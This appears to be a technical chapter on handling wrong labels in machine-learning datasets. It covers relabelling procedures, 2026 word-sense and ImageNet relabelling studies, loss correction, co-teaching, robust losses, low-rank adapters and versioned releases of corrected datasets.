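Yue and Vance correct such trends by combining the models' labels with a sample of human ones. Their method, Threadsafe, uses a model's scores to predict every label and to decide which comments people should rate, favouring those that affect the trend most and are hardest to predict. Every comment has a known chance of selection, so the human labels can correct the estimate without bias, even if the model is badly wrong. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rise in Haiku's labels. The method doesn't correct the labels of comments that nobody rated.

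## Correcting labels, removing them, or training around them

When reviewers doubt a label, changing it is only one of the options. The right choice depends on why the label is in doubt:

| What the reviewers find | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The definitions allow one category, and the recorded label is a different one | Correct the label | A request for a dark mode with the label "bug" |
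| The definitions don't settle the question for a whole group of items | Rewrite the definition and recheck the group | Complaints about slow performance |
| Two categories are defensible even under clear definitions | Keep both answers | The report about stored data that would not persist |
| No category fits, or the text is unreadable | Drop the item | A page that contains only "image not available" |

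Rewriting a category's definition usually takes the most work, because it can change the correct label for items that nobody flagged. Suppose 50 reports in the invented dataset are about slow performance, and the builder decides that these count as bugs. The builder then has to find and recheck all 50.

For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and judged about 12% of the old labels wrong. They expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but their annotators kept finding cases that the guidelines didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. The team revised category names and definitions during the work. They also dropped their rule of labelling every visible object, because the result depended on how hard each annotator looked for tiny ones. The annotators then began a second pass over the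 photographs they had already labelled, using the final guidelines.

A third of the photographs show objects from more than one category. Volkov and colleagues record all the prominent categories and accept any of them as correct. They exclude the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any category. Accepting several answers is fairer than insisting on one, but it also makes the test more lenient, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

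A builder can also mark ambiguous items and leave them in, so that users can report scores with and without them. Brunello and colleagues tagged 17.8% of the FOLIO sentences and 51% of the MALLS sentences as ambiguous. On the corrected FOLIO formulas, Gemma 4 scored 74.2% overall and 82.7% on unambiguous sentences, so much of its apparent weakness may come from sentences with several valid readings. On the 49 unambiguous MALLS sentences, two other models scored slightly lower than they did overall, but the difference amounts to only one or two sentences.

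### A relabelling procedure

A sound procedure prevents reviewers from copying the old label, the model or one another:

1. Write the category definitions, and the rule for settling disagreements, before the review starts.
2. Mix the flagged items with a random sample of unflagged ones. Hide the recorded label, the model's answer and whether the item was flagged.
3. Have two people label every item separately. Let them answer "cannot tell" or name two categories.
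4. If they agree, accept their answer. If they disagree, have a third person label the item in the same way and take the majority. Tag or remove the item if there is no majority.
5. Compare the results with the old labels, and record every change.

Suppose each reviewer mislabels 5% of the invented dataset's 1,000 reports, and their errors are independent. One reviewer would leave 50 wrong labels. Two reviewers would disagree on 95 reports and make the same mistake on two or three. If a third reviewer with the same error rate settles the disagreements, about seven wrong labels remain. More errors will remain if the reviewers share a misunderstanding, so the definitions have to come first.

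Brunello and colleagues used a less laborious method, in which each of two reviewers checked half of the items and then went over the other's half. For 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, the reviewers disagreed about whether the original formula was correct, and they settled these cases by discussion. Independent readings might have produced more disagreements, because the second reviewer of each item may have been influenced by the first one's verdict. Discussion can also favour the more confident reviewer, which a fixed rule for settling disagreements would avoid.

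### Estimating the errors that remain

The random sample of unflagged items shows how many errors the flags missed. If 1% of the unflagged labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no errors. Finding none therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For error-free samples of other sizes, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of items, so a sample of 100 only puts the rate below about 3%.

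If the reviewers find one error in 300 items, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%, and with three errors it is about 2.6%. If 19,000 of a dataset's 20,000 items were never flagged, even a rate just under 1% would mean almost 190 wrong labels among them.

### The word-sense study

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps on a standard test. In word sense disambiguation, a system reads a sentence and picks the meaning of one word from a list in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that divides meanings very finely. Maru and colleagues had already corrected the test's labels in 2022, so the study measures what that careful correction missed.

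The researchers ran eight versions of GPT-5.5 on all 4,917 items and flagged the 363 items where at least six versions disagreed with the label. A threshold of five would have flagged 59 more, and a threshold of one would have flagged 867 in total.

Three professional lexicographers then reviewed the flagged items separately. They saw the sentence and every WordNet sense of the word, but were not told which sense was the old label or which a model had chosen. They could also answer that no sense fitted. Under a rule fixed in advance, two matching answers decided the label. An item was removed from the dataset if at least two lexicographers could not answer or if all three chose different senses.

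| Outcome of the review | Items |
|---|---:|
| Old label confirmed | 96 |
| Label changed | 211 |
| Removed because at least two lexicographers could not answer | 27 |
| Removed because all three chose different senses | 29 |
| Total | 363 |

In a sentence about American companies winning stakes in two of ten auctioned fields, "fields" had been labelled as enclosed farmland. All three lexicographers chose the sense that covers oil fields. One removed item expressed a wish that political leaders were "mute", but the only available sense was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness.

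The review had two weaknesses. First, the screen highlighted the senses that the earlier annotators and the models had proposed as plausible, without showing the source of each. The instructions warned that a highlight was not a hint, but it could still have steered a hesitant lexicographer. Second, the researchers checked the 4,554 unflagged items using models from five families that had taken no part in the flagging, rather than having people check a random sample. All five families disagreed with the label on 0.35% of those items, and at least four did so on 1.1%. These figures leave out errors that the models share with the label. Having people check a random sample of 300 would have been less work than the 363 reviews and would have given an estimate based on human judgment.

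### One set of answers, three scores

Philippov and colleagues scored the same answers against three versions of the labels, using the 4,861 items that remained:

| System | Original labels | Labels corrected in 2022 | Labels corrected in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
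| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH, a specialised system trained on labelled text, led on the original labels but was about ten points behind the language models on the newest ones. In the last step, GPT-5.5 moved from third place among the language models to first. Its gain of 3.8 points may be slightly too high, because the lexicographers could change a label only if GPT-5.5 had disputed it. Claude Fable 5, which came out after GPT-5.5 had flagged the labels for review, gained 3.3 points, so most of the improvement can't come from that advantage. The three best scores are too close to rank the models reliably.

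### Why dropping hard items makes a test easier

The three best models scored only 65% to 68% on the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test. The 56 removed items were probably at least as hard. If GPT-5.5 had answered half of them correctly, its accuracy on the full set would have been 95.1% instead of 95.6%. That difference is larger than its lead over Claude Fable 5. Removing items that have no defensible answer is reasonable, but it raises the score without improving the model.

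The effect is larger when a builder removes mislabelled reports instead of correcting their labels. In the version of the invented dataset where half of the 200 feature requests are labelled "bug", a model that is right on 60% of feature requests and 95% of everything else has a true accuracy of 88%. If the builder removes all 140 mislabelled reports, 860 remain, of which only 100 are feature requests. The model's accuracy on this set is 90.9%, because the test now contains half as many feature requests, which the model gets wrong most often. Correcting the 140 labels would have given the true 88%.

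Merging categories also makes a test easier, but it can be justified if people can't apply the finer categories consistently. All three lexicographers chose the same WordNet sense on only 35.5% of the 363 reviewed items. For one sentence about a jury, two chose the everyday sense of "evidence" and the third chose the legal one. When Philippov and colleagues merged similar senses, all three agreed on 63.1% of the items and kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.74.

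Some of that rise is automatic, because two people are more likely to agree when they have fewer answers to choose from. As a control, the researchers merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes. This raised kappa by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.20 for the meaningful groups, so about half of the improvement came from removing distinctions that the lexicographers could not reliably draw.

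### Correcting the training labels

A wrong correction in a large training set adds one bad example among thousands, but in a test set it changes the score directly and favours any model that tends to give the same wrong answer. Models can therefore relabel training data on their own if the new labels are better on average, but people should decide the labels of a test set.

Philippov and colleagues tried this on SemCor, the collection of 226,036 labelled words on which most specialised word-sense systems learn. GPT-5.5 relabelled all of it for $866, and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B did the same for $155. Each of them disagreed with about 21% to 22% of the original labels. Nobody checked which side was right, so this isn't an error rate. The researchers then retrained three older systems on the new labels and changed nothing else. The table shows the results with GPT-5.5's labels:

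| System | Original test, old training labels | Original test, new training labels | 2022 test, old training labels | 2022 test, new training labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BEM | 77.7% | 81.1% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 84.8% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% | 87.6% |

The systems gained 2.4 to 3.4 points on the original test and 5.3 to 6.2 points on the 2022 version. People had labelled both tests, so the gains don't just reflect agreement with GPT-5.5. A noisy test hides some of the benefit of better training labels because it marks some correct answers as wrong. The gains on the original test were also smaller partly because it includes words with only one listed sense, on which no system can improve. Training on Gemma's labels produced similar gains.

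Almost all of the improvement came from items whose correct sense was not the first in WordNet's list, which is usually the most common sense. Accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points on these items and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on the others. The first sense made up 73.7% of the old SemCor labels and 68.1% of GPT-5.5's. The original annotators had apparently chosen the first sense too often, and the systems had learned to do the same.

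For comparison, the researchers built a modern system of the same type as BEM and trained it on the old labels. It scored 80.8% on the original test, 3.2 points more than BEM, so better labels improved the score about as much as several years of progress in model design. Training the modern system on the better labels brought the score to 83.6%.

Relabelling works well when a model can produce better labels than the original annotators. If it can't, builders can flip only the labels that a model disputes with high confidence. In Nahum and colleagues' experiments, this gave better results than removing those examples. In either case, builders should correct the test set first. Otherwise, a model that has stopped repeating the old errors can appear to get worse.

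### Loss correction

If relabelling is too expensive, a developer can keep the wrong labels and change the training so that they do less damage. Loss correction uses the transition matrix for this. In the invented dataset, people label 95% of bugs and 20% of non-bugs as "bug". If the model gives a report a 30% probability of being a bug, the probability that its recorded label is "bug" is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.425

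Training then compares 0.425, instead of 0.3, with the recorded label:

| Recorded label | Penalty without correction | Penalty with correction |
|---|---:|---:|
| "bug" | −log 0.3 = 1.20 | −log 0.425 = 0.86 |
| "not bug" | −log 0.7 = 0.36 | −log 0.575 = 0.55 |

The correction reduces the model's penalty for disagreeing with a "bug" label, because many "bug" labels are wrong. The reduction is greatest when the model is confident that the report is not a bug. If the model gives a report a 1% probability of being a bug and the label is "bug", the penalty falls from 4.61 to 1.57.

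Suppose that 42.5% of a large group of similar reports have the label "bug". With ordinary training, the model learns to predict a 42.5% probability of "bug" for these reports. With the correction, its penalty is lowest when it predicts 30%, which is the true share of bugs in the group if the matrix is right. When the model classifies new reports, the developer leaves out the matrix and uses the 30% directly.

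The method needs an accurate matrix. Developers usually estimate one by having people check a sample, but a sample of 300 reports would contain about 120 bugs, of which about six would be mislabelled. The estimated error rate for bugs could easily be between 2% and 10%.

The matrix also averages over each category. If half of the feature requests have the label "bug", the corrected model calculates a probability of (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.75 = 40% that a feature request is a bug. The model still correctly answers "not bug", but the true probability is zero. If 60% of the feature requests had the label "bug", the matrix would change slightly and the corrected probability would be 51%, so the model would answer "bug" for all of them.

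Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) found in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* that, on real text data, existing methods for handling wrong labels do not always improve BERT's text classification and can make it worse. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (Agro and Aldarmaki, 2023) reports that these tests included a transition matrix, which brought no gain on two datasets with patterned errors.

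### Selecting items with a small loss

Another approach is to train only on examples whose labels fit the model's predictions. In co-teaching, a developer trains two networks side by side. From each batch, each network picks the examples with the smallest loss, and the other network trains on them. Using two networks makes each one less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

Selecting examples by loss works if wrong labels have a larger loss than correct ones. Chong and colleagues tested this on TweetNLP. Random errors and errors that depended only on the category had distinctly high losses. The losses of errors made by people overlapped heavily with those of correct labels, so selecting by loss removes many correctly labelled examples and keeps many mislabelled ones.

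Agro and Aldarmaki tested co-teaching and several other methods on four datasets. Rules had labelled the Hausa and Yorùbá news texts, for example by putting any text that named an African country under "Africa". The wrong labels in TweetNLP and SNLI came from the answers of annotators who had disagreed with the final label. All test labels were clean, and the table gives accuracy averaged over five runs:

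| Training method | Hausa, 50% wrong | Yorùbá, 33% wrong | TweetNLP, 20% wrong | SNLI, 20% wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training, clean labels | 82.7% | 76.2% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training, noisy labels | 47.0% | 64.7% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| Co-teaching | 48.1% | 64.4% | 73.7% | 83.1% |
| CETA (trains where two classifiers agree) | 49.3% | 68.1% | 72.4% | 82.7% |
| Average of models trained on different subsets | 47.1% | 67.6% | 74.3% | 83.8% |
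| Remove items with a high loss, then retrain | 47.2% | 62.2% | 74.6% | 84.0% |

CETA improved accuracy by two to three points when the label errors came from rules, but reduced it when they came from people. When people had mislabelled 20% of the examples, no method in the table beat ordinary training by more than 0.2 points. Agro and Aldarmaki also tried error rates of 10% and 30%, where the largest gain was about one point, no more than the variation between runs.

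Removing items with a high loss barely reduced the share of wrong labels, from 33% to 31% in Yorùbá and from 50% to 47% in Hausa. The researchers chose their cut-off from losses between 6 and 8. A loss of 6 means the model gives the recorded label a probability of only 0.25%, so their rule could remove only extreme cases. A lower cut-off would have removed more wrong labels but also more correct ones. The researchers suggest using the losses to choose which labels people check, instead of deleting the items.

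The SNLI results may be weak evidence of how wrong labels affect accuracy. Changing 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, but many of the changed labels looked defensible. For example, one item pairs a description of a woman standing in front of a classroom of watching children with the statement that she is teaching them. Neutral is counted as the correct label and entailment as a wrong one.

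### Robust losses

A robust loss limits how strongly a single label can affect the model. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a label to which the model gives a probability near zero has a very large penalty. One alternative is mean absolute error. For two categories, it is 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives to the recorded label, so the penalty never exceeds 1.

Cross-entropy and mean absolute error differ in how strongly a label affects the model's score for it. If the model gives a label probability q, the gradient on that score has size 1 − q with cross-entropy and q(1 − q) with mean absolute error. For a label with a probability of 10%, these are 0.9 and 0.09. A model trained with mean absolute error therefore learns little from labels that contradict what it has already learned, including correct labels on unusual examples. This slows training, so many developers prefer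 a compromise called generalised cross-entropy.

A robust loss can't help when most of a group of similar items have the wrong label. If 60% of feature requests are labelled "bug", the average penalty under mean absolute error, a robust loss, is lowest when the model gives every feature request a 100% probability of being a bug. Under cross-entropy, the penalty is lowest at 60%, which at least shows that the labels disagree.

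Label smoothing, a related technique, lowers the target probability of the recorded label from 100% to something like 90%, so that training doesn't push the model towards complete certainty. It was one of the methods that brought no gain on the Hausa and Yorùbá data. Agro and Aldarmaki did not test a robust loss on errors made by people, but these errors often depend on the text, and robust losses protect least against errors of that kind.

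### Low-rank adapters

Developers often fine-tune large models with low-rank adapters because this takes less memory than full fine-tuning. The developer freezes a large table of the model's weights and trains two narrow tables whose product is added to it. The shared width of the narrow tables is the rank. For a 768 by 768 table, full fine-tuning can change 589,824 values independently, while an adapter of rank 8 has only 8 × (768 + 768 − 8) = 12,224 degrees of freedom.

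*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) argues that a low-rank adapter's limited capacity prevents a model from memorising wrong labels. An adapter can't reproduce every possible set of labels when there are many more examples than degrees of freedom. Regular patterns take up little capacity, so the model learns them and has to ignore many of the exceptions. Consistent with this, adapters of rank 2 or 4 could not fit all the labels of a noisy news dataset, while ranks of 32 and 64 came close even with 40% wrong labels.

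Steele also derives the rank that balances underfitting against memorisation, which falls as the noise rate rises. Under the assumptions Steele considers typical, however, the formula gives a best rank only 7% to 11% lower with 40% wrong labels than with none. It is therefore a poor reason to choose a much smaller adapter for noisy data.

With 30% random label errors, ordinary training with adapters reached 91.5% on news topics and 88.0% on film reviews. Steele's method, which compares a low-rank and a high-rank adapter to find wrong labels, reached 91.5% and 86.5%. The experiments did not include full fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the adapters protected against the errors.

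Other evidence suggests that adapters give only limited protection against wrong labels. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Qwen2 and Llama-2 were both fine-tuned with adapters, and Qwen2's accuracy still fell nearly to chance at the highest noise rate. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) cites an earlier finding that adapters' limited capacity helps against wrong labels but also makes it harder to learn from correct ones.

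Steele's experiments and the Qwen2 tests used artificially reversed labels. Human errors are likely to be a harder test, because they can follow patterns, which take little capacity to learn. A small adapter can learn the rule "feature requests are bugs" as easily as the correct rule.

### A small clean set

Developers can also pay for a small number of reliable labels and combine them with the noisy ones. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, compared several ways of doing this on the Civil Comments dataset. They treated the original human labels as clean and kept them for 46,232 comments, or 5% of the data. For the other 878,620, they used labels from classifiers they had trained to imitate the human raters.

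The scores are ROC AUC against human labels. Training on the clean 5% alone scored about the same as training on everything, at 94.2% to 94.3%. A model with separate output layers for clean and noisy labels reached 94.7%. Training on everything and then fine-tuning on only the clean labels worked best. Every method, including loss correction, then scored between 94.86% and 94.94%, so the clean labels mattered more than the choice of method.

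The benefit also depends on how accurate the noisy labels are. When Nanda and colleagues improved the accuracy of the noisy labels from 95% to 95.5%, the advantage of the final step over mixing the data shrank from 0.6 to 0.1 points.

None of the methods removed bias against certain groups. Nanda and colleagues compared harmless comments that mentioned a religion, race or similar identity with other harmless comments. Every model rated the comments that mentioned an identity as more toxic about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. The human labels were also biased, though less so than the artificial ones, and a clean set can't correct a bias it shares. The noisy labels came from a model, so these results may not hold for human errors.

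For a small dataset, relabelling everything may take less work than any of these methods. If a reviewer reads one report per minute, two separate readings of all 1,000 invented reports take about 33 hours. Relabelling also produces a reliable test set, which is needed anyway to find out whether a training method has helped.

### Releasing a corrected dataset

A corrected dataset needs a new version number, because scores on it aren't comparable with earlier ones. GPT-5.5 scores 95.6% on word sense disambiguation with the 2026 labels, but the same answers score 85.4% with the original labels, on which SANDWiCH scores higher. Publications should therefore give the label version with every score.

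Philippov and colleagues released their labels as a frozen file with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. Later corrections will appear as a second version. For every reviewed item, users can see what each lexicographer chose, so they can trace any change to its evidence. The relabelled SemCor files keep each old label beside the new one.

An entry in a change log for the invented dataset might record that version 1.1 changed report 417 from "bug" to "not bug", that both reviewers chose the new label, and that this label follows from the rule on feature requests. Keeping the old label allows users to rescore earlier results, reverse a correction they disagree with, or study the original errors. Removed items belong in the log too, with the reason, since removing them changes the difficulty of the test.

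Dataset builders have to weigh improving labels against keeping them stable. Volkov and colleagues invite users to submit corrections and want their ImageNet labels to keep evolving. Numbered versions make this possible without changing a test while people are using it.

### Errors that survive in copies

Researchers may keep using the original labels after others publish corrections. Volkov and colleagues note that most researchers still use ImageNet's 2012 labels, although several teams have corrected them.

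Other test sets have taken over ImageNet's photographs or its list of categories. To estimate the errors in six of them, Volkov and colleagues took the photographs on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. They then counted how often that answer contradicted the label:

| Derived test set | Corrected ImageNet, same categories | Derived set | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
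| ImageNetV2 | 4.7% | 11.2% | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.6% | 14.8% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.0% | 5.0% | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.7% | 13.4% | 2.8 |
| ObjectNet | 5.3% | 9.0% | 1.7 |
| CounterAnimal | 2.0% | 4.8% | 2.4 |

Volkov and colleagues conclude that the derived sets inherit and amplify labelling errors, with estimated error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's. The comparison doesn't support "amplify", because it uses corrected labels for ImageNet and uncorrected ones for the derived sets. The original ImageNet labels, about 12% of which are wrong, could well have looked as bad. Some of the derived sets are also harder, such as ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that mislead classifiers, so two models may agree on a wrong answer more often there. The figures still suggest that thousands of labels in the derived sets are wrong despite the corrections to ImageNet.

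Errors can persist in a dataset's text as well as its labels. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for mistakes that official bodies had already corrected. The European Union publishes corrections to its laws separately and leaves the original text unchanged. EurlexResources, a dataset for training legal language models, contains the laws as first published. It still had the error in 1,989 (95.5%) of the 2,082 cases Gracia could test. For example, its French version of one directive requires employers to keep records for at least one year, but the corrected version requires two.

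The errors had also spread to other websites. Gracia searched FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages, for the uncorrected wording of 1,764 passages of EU law that had been corrected, and found at least 124 (7.0%). All but 11 of these were on sites outside the EU's own. A sample from a second collection also contained 60 of 2,321 known errors in internet standards (2.6%). Gracia found the corrected text in a later page for only two of those 60.

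An AI model made almost all of the judgments in this study, and Gracia changed the search rule for EurlexResources after the original rule failed a first check. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a rate of 95.5% would still be high after correcting for a fairly large error. The high rate also has a simple cause, since Gracia found no EU corrections in the part of the dataset checked for them.

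Dates and version labels can help readers of such copies. Gracia showed five language models the wrong and the corrected passage side by side and asked which one applied. Without other information, they chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, about chance. When each passage had its date and a note saying whether it was the original or a correction, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and the four larger models almost always did. The note made the question easy, and Gracia did not test whether it would work equally well inside training data. A dataset copy that names its version and links to the change log gives users the same kind of information.
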